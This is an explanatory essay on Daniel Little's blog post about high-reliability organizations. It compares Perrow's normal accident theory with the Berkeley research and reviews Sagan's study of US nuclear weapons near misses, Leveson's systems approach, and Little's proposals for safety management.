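# Daniel Little on High-Reliability Organizations and Scott Sagan's The Limits of Safety

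## Two theories about accidents in hazardous organizations

A high-reliability organization runs a hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than its dangers would suggest. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea in the 1980s while studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power. They concluded that properly designed and managed organizations can run hazardous technologies with very few serious failures, a view called high-reliability theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued for a more pessimistic view, normal accident theory, which holds that some technologies will sometimes fail catastrophically however well people run them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two competing theories against the history of US nuclear weapons.

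The philosopher Daniel Little took up the dispute on 28 December 2019 in *High reliability organizations*, a post on his blog, *Understanding Society*. Little is a professor at the University of Michigan-Dearborn and was its chancellor from 2000 to 2018, according to UM-Dearborn's *Daniel Little, Ph.D*. He has written the blog on the philosophy of social science since 2007 and offers it as "open-source philosophy". He regularly discusses large technological disasters there. In a 2008 post, *Explaining technology failure*, he drew on Perrow to argue that the roots of such disasters often lie in the organizations that design, use or control the technology. If so, better organizations should have fewer disasters. In the 2019 post, he asked whether any arrangements and practices consistently reduce the number and harm of accidents in high-risk enterprises, or whether the high-reliability organization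 is "more chimera than reality".

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His argument, which he condensed in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail from time to time. Engineers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups, which handle most single failures. Occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody anticipated, and the safeguards do not handle the combination.

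How likely this is depends on interactive complexity. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effect on a station near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has many more hidden connections. In explaining Perrow, SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations* points out that checking every combination in advance is hopeless because there are far more possible combinations of three or four failures than there are components. A system of 1,000 components has about 166 million different sets of three.

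Complexity alone need not end in disaster. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Complex systems become dangerous when they are also tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone has time to diagnose and stop it. Perrow reserves the term "system accident", or "normal accident", for accidents in which several failures interact in a system with both properties. He calls them normal because the possibility of them is built into the system, though they may be very rare.

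Three Mile Island was his model case. An Ohio University course review of *Normal Accidents* describes the sequence. On 28 March 1979, perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal and probably triggered a false signal, which stopped two pumps in the plant's secondary cooling system, the loop that carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. The operator confirmed that the pumps were running, but they had no effect. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators naturally took this to mean that it had closed.

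All of this happened within thirteen seconds. Nobody discovered the closed valves for eight minutes, and the relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes while 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped. The instruments indicated that a pressure-control tank was about to overfill with water, which the operators had been trained to avoid. They followed procedure and cut back the emergency injection of water into the reactor, which was actually losing water. More than half the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that prevented a worse outcome. Three of the four failures had happened before, and Perrow says the crew could easily have handled any of the four separately. He therefore concludes, in a passage Little quotes from the book, that "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

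Perrow therefore concluded that where a complex and tightly coupled system could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it so that its parts interact more simply and failures spread less easily. SINTEF lists large nuclear power stations and strategic nuclear weapons among the technologies he would discard. Redesign can reduce efficiency, which is often the reason for complexity and tight coupling. Perrow's example is the Canadian CANDU reactor, reportedly more forgiving than American designs but far less efficient. He allowed that engineers might in time make nuclear plants highly reliable, but in *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents*, written after the 2011 disaster in Japan, he still argued that accidents of this kind will inevitably occur.

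The theory covers fewer disasters than its name might suggest. Perrow did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as true system accidents, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes. He also had trouble measuring complexity and coupling. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote a footnote in which he concedes that he may have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. They add that his classification fits the record poorly. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons fall in his most dangerous category but have very few such accidents, while mining, which he rates as much simpler, has always been dangerous.

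### The Berkeley studies

The Berkeley researchers asked why certain hazardous operations had not failed badly when, by the standard reasoning about organizations, they should have by then. Perrow's book had sharpened this puzzle. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the physicist Gene Rochlin and the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts led the project, and the organizational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. La Porte and Perrow had both served on the commission that President Carter set up after Three Mile Island, as Bourrier (2011) notes in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*.

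The researchers chose air traffic control, the power operations of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, and flight operations on the nuclear carriers Enterprise and Carl Vinson, and later added the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They watched ordinary work instead of reconstructing accidents. Over three years, they went to sea for five to ten days at a time, took up different posts around the ship and learned some of the jobs. The carriers impressed them most. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported that the crews were young and largely inexperienced, that half the officers were replaced each year, and that each ship had to rebuild its working environment about every eighteen months. Long experience and stable teams, which the power company and air traffic control both relied on, could not explain the Navy's record.

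The researchers looked for the explanation in how people worked together. Roberts lists the main findings in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later account of the project. Decisions followed the hierarchy in routine operations, but in an emergency or at high tempo they passed to whoever had the relevant expertise. Managers monitored these decisions and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. Training was continuous. On the carriers, one crew member watched what another was doing, and crews had twenty different communication devices, so warnings could get through in more than one way.

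High-reliability theory doesn't require anyone to be unusually careful or clever. A sailor will sometimes miss a hazard, but a colleague is watching, and a junior expert who sees the problem has the authority to act. The group can therefore be more rational than its members. Little quotes Sagan's summary of this belief, which is that organizations "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

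Roberts acknowledges that research on high-reliability organizations mostly picks organizations because they already seem reliable. Without badly run aircraft carriers for comparison, nobody can tell which of the observed habits produced the safety record. The label is also loosely defined. In 1990 Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any organization still in business would pass that test, and that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

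Their more serious objection is that the Berkeley sites may not be the kind of system Perrow was writing about. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep wide gaps between aircraft, which leaves time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a plane. Dulac and colleagues conclude that these systems are loosely coupled and that their good record supports Perrow. This weakens the Berkeley case against Perrow, but it is also somewhat encouraging for accident prevention, because people chose to keep the gaps between aircraft.

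### Four points of dispute

Bourrier credits Sagan with making the two bodies of work open rivals, one "optimistic" and the other "pessimistic". The Berkeley group had already discussed Perrow's arguments, but Sagan set out the two positions point by point. *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Brazilian course slides on Sagan's first chapter, reproduces the comparison under four headings: the priority that leaders give to safety, redundancy, decentralized authority backed by a strong culture, and learning.

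High-reliability theorists begin with leadership. They argue that if leaders clearly and consistently put avoiding serious failures first, the rest of the organization will follow. Normal-accident theorists reply that organizations have several goals at once and that safety competes with the others. Production pressure, the pressure to meet schedules, output targets or budgets, persists even when a chief executive calls safety the first priority. Dulac and colleagues cite the period before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, when NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers counting down to a space station construction deadline. They also point out that the Berkeley researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when landing aircraft safely was the main purpose of the exercise and the captain could cancel flights in bad weather. Defenders of high-reliability theory can answer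 that some organizations are not free to sacrifice safety for other goals. One of Rochlin's proposed criteria for a high-reliability organization is that it must stay safe in order to be allowed to operate at all. But that condition comes from outside the organization, and leaders cannot create it by committing to safety.

Redundancy means using backup parts, people or channels so that one failure does not disable the whole system. On the high-reliability view, it lets engineers and managers build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. As an invented example, suppose that each of two alarms fails once in every 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both alarms fail together once in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100). Suppose that a shared cause, such as a power cut, also disables both alarms once in 1,000 demands. The chance of joint failure becomes 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001), or about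 0.0011, which is eleven times as high. A third alarm of the same kind would barely help, because the power cut would disable it too. Two alarms are still much better than one in this example, but they are far less safe than they would be if their failures were independent.

Besides pointing to shared causes of failure, normal-accident theorists object that backups add complexity and can encourage people to take risks. Challenger's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, at each joint, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Leveson and colleagues add that confidence in the second seal helped persuade officials to launch in cold weather. Sometimes a safety device starts the accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra precaution broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. These cases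 show that backups can do harm, but not that they do more harm than good on average. Leveson and colleagues fault Perrow for treating redundancy as though it were the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can also eliminate a hazard or simplify the design.

High-reliability theorists claim that people close to a problem must be free to act on it at once. A strong safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how members treat danger in daily work, keeps their separate decisions consistent, and continuous operations and training maintain those habits. Perrow thought that a system both complex and tightly coupled makes contradictory demands on authority. Operators need discretion because only people on the spot can make sense of an unexpected interaction. But a fast-spreading failure calls for an immediate, coordinated response, and only the top of the organization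 can see the whole system. He considered it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to centralize and decentralize at the same time. The carriers partly answer this objection, since authority there moves up and down with the tempo of work. But when an emergency needs local judgement and central coordination in the same minute, the organization has to rely on culture to keep decisions consistent. Sagan lists two objections to this reliance in his normal-accident column: the discipline needed to instil such a culture resembles military discipline and conflicts with democratic values, and people cannot rehearse an event that no one has imagined.

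Finally, the two theories disagree about how well organizations can learn. Both accept that trial and error is dangerous when the first error could be catastrophic. High-reliability theorists hold that organizations can still learn from smaller mistakes and from near misses, events that could have led to a serious accident but did not, and can supplement these lessons with simulations. The opposing view is that organizations rarely get usable facts, because causes are ambiguous, staff underreport their errors, and people with something to lose rewrite the history. Perrow observed that investigators tend to blame operators first, which makes retraining look sufficient and diverts attention from the design. He also faulted investigators who find conditions A and B at the site of an accident for seldom looking for plants that had both conditions but no accident. Judgements of safety can depend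 on the outcome alone. Shortly before a toxic leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia in the 1980s, federal inspectors had declared the plant very safe. After the leak, they described it as an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

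## Sagan's study of nuclear weapons accidents and near misses

Sagan tested the two theories on US nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and equipment that determine when the country's nuclear weapons can be used. He chose it because normal accident theory seemed unlikely to hold there. Preventing an accidental nuclear war was the highest political priority, and the leaders responsible would have suffered its effects too. The armed forces could pay for backup systems. They could also isolate, train and discipline their members more strictly than a democratic society would accept in a civilian power plant, which removed one objection to relying on culture. The safety record also seemed excellent, since no accident had caused a nuclear explosion and no false warning had started a war. If the problems Perrow described appeared even here, they would probably appear in organizations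 with fewer advantages.

The absence of accidental war fits both theories, so Sagan looked at events that had stopped short of it. His comparison of the theories implies that if high-reliability theory is right, there should have been few dangerous incidents, and commanders should have corrected their causes. If normal accident theory is right, there should have been many near misses despite the good record. Some should have begun in the safety arrangements themselves, and the people involved should often have misreported what went wrong.

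Sagan spent several years seeking classified military records. He later donated some documents to the National Security Archive in Washington, which published them in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). They include a commander's letter to the Air Force chief of staff, an internal chronology of false alarms and part of a command's annual history. Officers wrote such papers for their superiors and had reasons to protect themselves, but they are more candid than what the Pentagon told reporters at the time.

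### Two incidents in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two governments were close to war. Strategic Air Command, which controlled American long-range bombers and land-based missiles, took over the test silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Its crews fitted nuclear warheads to nine missiles. They left one Atlas intercontinental missile unarmed because it was due for a test flight that week, and they launched it at four in the morning on 26 October. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Sagan stresses that the launch went ahead "without further orders from Washington political authorities".

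The Air Force had approved the test before the crisis, and arming the other missiles was part of the alert, so each step was reasonable by itself. But as a result, a base newly armed for nuclear war fired a long-range missile at the height of the confrontation. A Soviet analyst who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the test for the start of an attack. Nobody had planned this combination, and apparently nobody at the base noticed it.

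It is hard to say how close this came to disaster, because Sagan could not establish whether Soviet intelligence detected the launch. Arms Control Wonk notes that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962. According to Bowlus, in *How Vandenberg Became a ‘One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists’*, Strategic Air Command declared its operations in the crisis a complete success and said that it had cancelled training exercises. Yet the Air Force had announced the Atlas flight as routine training, and a California newspaper had printed the announcement the next day. Sagan learned that nobody in Washington had known of the launch, nobody investigated it and nothing changed as a result. Some people suspect that the generals intended a provocation, but Sagan told Bowlus in an interview that the launch was "mindlessness".

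Two days after the launch, early on 28 October, operators at a US radar station picked up a satellite near Cuba just as someone ran a test tape simulating a Soviet attack. The tape seemed to confirm that the satellite was a missile on its way to Florida, and the station reported an attack. Officials had time to wait, and they worked out the mistake only after the expected explosion did not occur.

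### The Thule bomber

The crash at Thule, Greenland, is Sagan's main example in discussing redundancy. A radar station there monitored the route that Soviet missiles would take to North America, which made it a likely first target. If its signal stopped, commanders could not tell whether a Soviet weapon had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead, whose crew could tell headquarters whether the base was still there.

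The bomber's flight was part of a practice, in force since 1961, of keeping nuclear-armed aircraft in the air day and night so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. In 1968, the B-52 at Thule caught fire and crashed while carrying four nuclear bombs. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) recounts from Sagan's book that the bombs' conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium over a large area, but there was no nuclear explosion.

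The wreck lay about seven miles from the radar station. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) explains what could have happened if the bomber had hit the station. The radar would have stopped reporting, and the bomber would not have answered when headquarters called to find out why. One fire would have made two supposedly independent channels falsely indicate an attack. The lack of warnings from other sensors would have been little reassurance, because without Thule the United States might not have detected a real attack until warheads exploded over its cities. Unlike the power cut in the earlier example, the shared cause would have been the backup itself, and the result would have been a false warning instead of a missed one.

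This false warning never occurred, and the argument depends on what commanders would have done if it had. It is still a good example of Perrow's claim about backups, because planners added the aircraft specifically to prevent a misunderstanding. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States ended its airborne alert the day after the crash, which high-reliability theorists can cite in their favor. The United States responded quickly to Thule, but it was slow to end a practice that had already caused several accidents in seven years.

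### False warnings at NORAD, 1979–80

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organization, ran the missile warning centre in Colorado. On 9 November 1979, its displays showed a massive Soviet attack, as did those at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president was meant to command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recounts that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

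Software that simulated an attack for tests had somehow passed into the live displays, but reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of funds. In March 1980, the commander told the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" now prevented a repetition, although he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

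The next serious alarm, caused by a different fault, came less than three months later. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed it for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command post received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles.

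The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were transmitting. A routine meant to keep the warning system dependable had therefore generated false warnings. On 6 June, when NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, the false warnings returned and the bomber crews started their engines again.

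The officers recognized the error within minutes. The satellites and some of the radars sent data directly to all the command posts, and this data showed no missiles. The reported numbers also made no sense as an attack and differed from one command post to another. But some precautions continued after they were no longer needed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat and stayed up for several hours.

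NORAD then changed the format of the test message, installed a display of its outgoing messages and added checks to its software. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to check NORAD's warnings against the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. NORAD also got a separate test computer, a kind of purchase that had been unaffordable before the first alarm.

### Sagan's verdict

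Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this history better than high-reliability theory. Borrie (2014) reports in *A Limit to Safety* that Sagan found in the nuclear command system every feature he had listed under normal accident theory. Sagan attributed the escape from war partly to individual common sense and outside circumstances, but above all to luck.

Sagan also gave organizational politics a larger role in explaining why the dangers persisted. Perrow's complexity and coupling explain how small faults combine, but not why an organization fails to correct its weaknesses after a near miss. Sagan's explanation is that officials have interests of their own, which an honest inquiry can threaten. If a cheap chip or a careless operator caused a false alarm, the remedy is cheap and the designers and commanders are blameless, but if the warning system's design is at fault, senior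 people have to answer for it. Sagan argued that the false warnings came from deeper design problems, and that defense officials blamed the chip and the tape and persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

Misreporting makes this worse because later investigators rely on the reports. After the 1979 alarm, the State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been none. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown was more candid than Sagan's general charge might suggest. In July 1980 he told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark in the margin. Brown also warned that another, unrelated malfunction might someday produce another false alert, and he relied on human judgement to catch it.

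Sagan did not think the officers were incompetent. In the book's closing passage, which Milan transcribes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he describes a task that no organization could perform perfectly. Political leaders demanded that the forces always be ready to attack instantly and never have a serious accident or an unauthorized launch. These demands often conflict, since a weapon that crews can fire quickly has fewer barriers against firing by mistake. Sagan judged that the military had been less successful than the public knew, but more successful than anyone should reasonably have expected. He wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who say that nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever, and he objected to their appeals to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

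Evidence released since 1993 supports his point about the record. Blair (2014), reviewing the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, cites a document that lists incidents involving at least 1,200 US weapons between 1950 and 1968, including thirty-two serious accidents. Borrie describes a 1961 accident in which a B-52 jettisoned two four-megaton bombs over North Carolina. One bomb began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety device had failed.

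### Replies to Sagan

La Porte complained in 1994 that Sagan had misdescribed the Berkeley research and was attacking a straw man. Explaining how a few organizations with good records work is more modest than guaranteeing safety to any organization that copies them, and Sagan's cases do little to undermine such an explanation. But they do count against the broader belief that good design and management can make up for human frailties even in the most dangerous systems. If high-reliability theorists give up that belief, they avoid Sagan's objection but can offer less reassurance about nuclear weapons.

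Leveson and colleagues call Sagan's collection of near misses "masterful" but argue that readers could take it as evidence either of how lucky the world has been or of how well defended the system is. Sagan also recognized this problem and called it "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase the Hudson Institute quotes in a discussion of false alarms.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war does not establish how high the risk was. If, for illustration, the chance of such a war was 1 per cent in each year from 1945 to 1993, independently of other years, the chance of avoiding one for all 48 years would be 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62 per cent. If the annual risk was only 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 95 per cent. Avoiding war is quite likely in both cases, though one annual risk is ten times the other.

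Near misses are more informative when it is clear what kept them from becoming accidents. In June 1980, officers compared NORAD's messages with direct sensor data, as the system's designers had intended. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", and they have a good case for that night. NORAD and the other command posts also had plenty of practice, since they held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to the next level of conference, which brought in more senior officers, and none led to the final level, which would have included the president.

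Other cases support Sagan's view. No safeguard kept the Thule bomber away from the radar station or stopped the Atlas launch. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. This set off an alarm at an air base in Wisconsin that wrongly signalled war. An official drove onto the runway to stop the pilots, but safety plans should not depend on such quick thinking.

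Sagan replied that the same false warning in 1980 could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. This was plausible because one of the four alarms that went to the next level came from a real Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles on 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed. Human judgement worked well in June partly because the sensors detected no launches.

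Sagan's policy recommendations are also disputed. In *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, he suggested that Washington might share safety designs and advice on secure storage with new nuclear states. He warned that a broad programme could backfire if it gave those states the wrong idea about what they could safely do. He also favoured modernizing existing arsenals and working to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. These recommendations are hard to reconcile with his diagnosis. If accidents will happen wherever nuclear-armed states confront one another, modernization leaves the main danger in place, and pressure on would-be nuclear states may create new confrontations. Even if his evidence about accidents is entirely sound, it may not settle which policy to adopt.

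### Research since 2025

Sagan wrote mainly about American forces. The danger of a false alarm or a misread missile test also depended on how the Soviet Union would have reacted, and Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives some reason to think it would have reacted slowly. Early Soviet missiles were kept without their warheads, which a separate organization stored, and Soviet bombers apparently never patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. Under later Soviet procedures, the leadership could respond to an alarm by issuing a preliminary command, which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leadership decided whether to retaliate.

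This makes it less likely that the Vandenberg test would have provoked an immediate missile attack. It also changes the significance of the best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, when the duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of several American missiles to be false. On Podvig's account, a launch would have required further steps after the alarm, although Petrov is usually credited with averting a nuclear war. The Soviet Union had in effect loosened the coupling between warning and response, which supports the view that engineers and planners can choose how tightly coupled a system is. Podvig cautions that the Soviet record is fragmentary, with almost no documents on accidents. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed launching on reliable warning of a missile attack.

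Naval weapons were an exception to central storage, since crews had custody of nuclear torpedoes at sea. Some short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba were also operational. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, argues that Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both had trouble controlling their forces once units left their peacetime routines and deployed in the crisis. Yet each leader believed that the other was in full control, and so read local actions as deliberate moves. This strengthens Sagan's account of 1962 because it explains how an unplanned event could have led to war even if neither leader wanted one. Together, the two studies suggest that some of the danger came from the forces at sea and in Cuba rather than from Soviet long-range missiles.

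### How Little uses the book

In his 2019 post, Little uses *The Limits of Safety* only for its account of the debate. He does not retell the nuclear cases or say whether he accepts Sagan's verdict. He also asks what consistently reduces accidents, which is a broader question than Sagan's. A practice that prevents half of all accidents could count as an answer, even if some accidents remain inevitable.

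## The conditions Little sets out for running hazardous technology safely

Little begins the 2019 post with Perrow's doubt that the nuclear industry can run its plants safely. He contrasts Perrow with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who studies the same kind of accident but is more confident that better engineering and organization can prevent it. Little thinks the goal should be to identify the failings in behaviour, organization and regulation that make accidents more likely or more severe, and to look for changes that reduce them. This goal is compatible with Perrow's view that a few accidents will always happen.

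Little presents the high-reliability researchers as sharing this approach. Leveson, however, is critical of them. Although she thinks Perrow is too pessimistic, she and her co-authors argue that the advice from high-reliability research is of little use in complex systems. Dulac and colleagues warn that following some of it could lead to accidents. Little's conditions therefore come from two schools that disagree, and some of the conditions are in tension with each other.

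### Leveson's theory of control

Investigators usually trace an accident back through a chain of events to a broken part or a mistaken operator. In a 2016 post on *Understanding Society*, *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, Little presents Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It is built on constraints, limits on behaviour that keep a system out of dangerous states. One of her examples is that the power must never be on while the access door is open. Accidents happen when the people and devices responsible for these constraints fail to enforce them adequately.

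Enforcement takes place at several levels. In the door example, a switch might cut the power, a manager might check that nobody has disabled the switch, and a regulator might inspect the manager's records. Each level constrains the one below and depends on information from it. Dulac and colleagues cite Walkerton, Ontario, where the province closed a government water-testing laboratory and nobody required the private companies that took over to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries. Officials could no longer oversee the water supply effectively, and contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven.

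Perrow's system accidents begin with several small failures, but Leveson's model also covers accidents in which no component fails. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software treated them as one and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as designed, so neither more reliable parts nor a second copy of the same software would have saved the lander.

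In *System safety* (2018), Little separates flaws in a system's design from dysfunction in the organization that runs it. He thinks Leveson tends to mix the two. In a nuclear processing plant, radioactive solutions can start a chain reaction if workers bring too much of the material close together. Managers can train and supervise workers to keep containers of it apart, or engineers can design containers that cannot be brought close enough to start a reaction. Well-designed containers still work when a worker is tired or a supervisor is absent, but equipment also depends on the organization that maintains it. Little cites Leveson's account of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, where gauges were out of service, alarms were deficient and cost cutting had weakened maintenance and staffing. Many decisions had gradually reduced the margin of safety until a slight error was enough to cause a disaster.

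### Weick and Sutcliffe's five maxims

Little draws on Sagan's summary of high-reliability research for the features that its theorists stress, such as committed leadership, redundancy and decentralized authority. He takes more practical advice from *Managing the Unexpected*, by Karl Weick and the organizational scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe. Many of the book's examples come from business, including a detailed study of the 2008 collapse of the bank Washington Mutual. Little reduces the book's recommendations to five maxims.

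The book advises organizations to pay attention to weak signals of unexpected events. A refinery pump that keeps failing may be a nuisance or the start of something worse. Employees have to notice such signals, and managers have to be willing to hear about them, because early warning leaves more time to find a solution.

Little also says managers should avoid extreme simplification, by which he means treating a strange event as a familiar and harmless one. His example is the space shuttle Columbia. A piece of foam struck the shuttle during lift-off, and senior NASA managers dismissed the evidence because debris had struck shuttles many times before. Little's advice is hard to apply. According to Dulac and colleagues, NASA had known for two decades that foam was coming off but did not fully understand the problem. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and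 NASA had over 3,000 waivers in effect at any time, allowing flights despite unresolved problems. The hard part was deciding which of these problems to put first, and a general instruction to be alert does not help much with that.

Close attention to operations is meant to prevent the failures of distant management. Little gives Boeing, then in the middle of the 737 MAX crisis, as an example of the danger, because it had moved its headquarters to Chicago, far from its engineers and factories around Seattle. The move may have been a symptom of executives' indifference to engineering rather than a cause of it, and Little says only that it "illustrates a hands-off attitude".

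A commitment to resilience means being able to keep going, or recover, after a serious mishap. Little applies this to both equipment and people. No single failure should disable the whole system, and a loss of electrical power should not also stop the flow of cooling water. A resilient team has several capable members who can work out a new solution together.

Finally, organizations should defer to expertise. Weick and Sutcliffe describe companies that lost essential knowledge because front-line experts left or became discouraged, and executives who overrode the recommendations of better-informed subordinates.

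### What the maxims leave out

Little observes that the maxims are largely about how people think. He names six things that other work on high-reliability organizations stresses and that Weick and Sutcliffe do not highlight:

- a high priority for safety among top managers, which unavoidably competes with cost and profit
- a safety executive with real power who is independent of the production and business executives
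- some decentralization of control
- redundancy
- training aimed at the safety of the whole system as well as at personal safety
- a culture of honesty and compliance

Little calls training, culture and the priority top managers give to safety important, but he is less sure of decentralization and redundancy, writing only of their "possible benefits". The maxims do partly cover redundancy, since his own account of resilience includes protection against single failures. His main addition to the features he took from Sagan is the safety executive.

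Little developed the point about training five days later, in *The power of case studies in system safety* (2020). He argues that companies train people to prevent falls, cuts and lost working days, although safety experts agree that the greater danger in a complex plant comes from how the whole system can fail. He proposes a week-long course for senior managers, with detailed case studies of disasters and simulations of realistic emergencies. His evidence is that master's students in his course came to understand disasters much better and produced sophisticated group projects. This is encouraging, but it does not show that they would later run a plant more safely. Dulac and colleagues caution about learning from stories, because engineers already have more rigorous methods of working out how a system could fail, and serious accidents have happened when organizations used less complete ones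 instead.

At the end of the 2019 post, Little says that the management literature has room for a handbook of research on high-reliability organizations and that no such book exists. But Stanford University Press had published one in 2018, *Organizing for Reliability*, which Rangaraj Ramanujam edited with Karlene Roberts of the Berkeley project. Hoyle (2018) reviewed it in *ORCHSE Book Review* more than a year before Little's post. Its chapters are by more than a dozen experts, so perhaps Little wanted something more systematic, but it covers some of what he found missing in Weick and Sutcliffe. For example, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai explain that production pressure can erode safety because efficiency is always rewarded while major accidents are rare, so an organization can drift for years before anything goes badly wrong.

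### The safety executive

In *Empowering the safety officer?* (2018), Little argues that the normal chain of command has a built-in tendency to protect schedules and avoid expensive delays. Managers who answer for revenue or reputation may hesitate to raise a hazard. He therefore wants a safety executive outside that chain whose only interest is safety and who has the power to stop the work.

His example is the launch of Challenger in January 1986. He tells the story more fully in *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), which draws on a memoir by Allan McDonald, a manager at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, the forecast was for temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 degrees, because cold made the rubber seals slower to close the joints. NASA officials objected strongly.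 Thiokol's executives conferred with their engineers, who did not change their minds, and then overruled them. One executive told the vice president of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Little thinks there is a good chance that an empowered safety officer would have listened to the engineers and halted the launch.

Little blames the launch decision on executives who put business interests ahead of safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a long study of the decision, rejects the picture of managers knowingly gambling with lives. She explains the decision by the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. Her explanation casts doubt on Little's remedy. An officer with different interests could have stopped executives from putting the schedule ahead of safety, but if NASA had come to regard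 damaged seals as acceptable, an officer who had attended the same reviews might have done so too. The engineers' objection that night favours Little, since it at least gave an independent officer a clear warning to act on.

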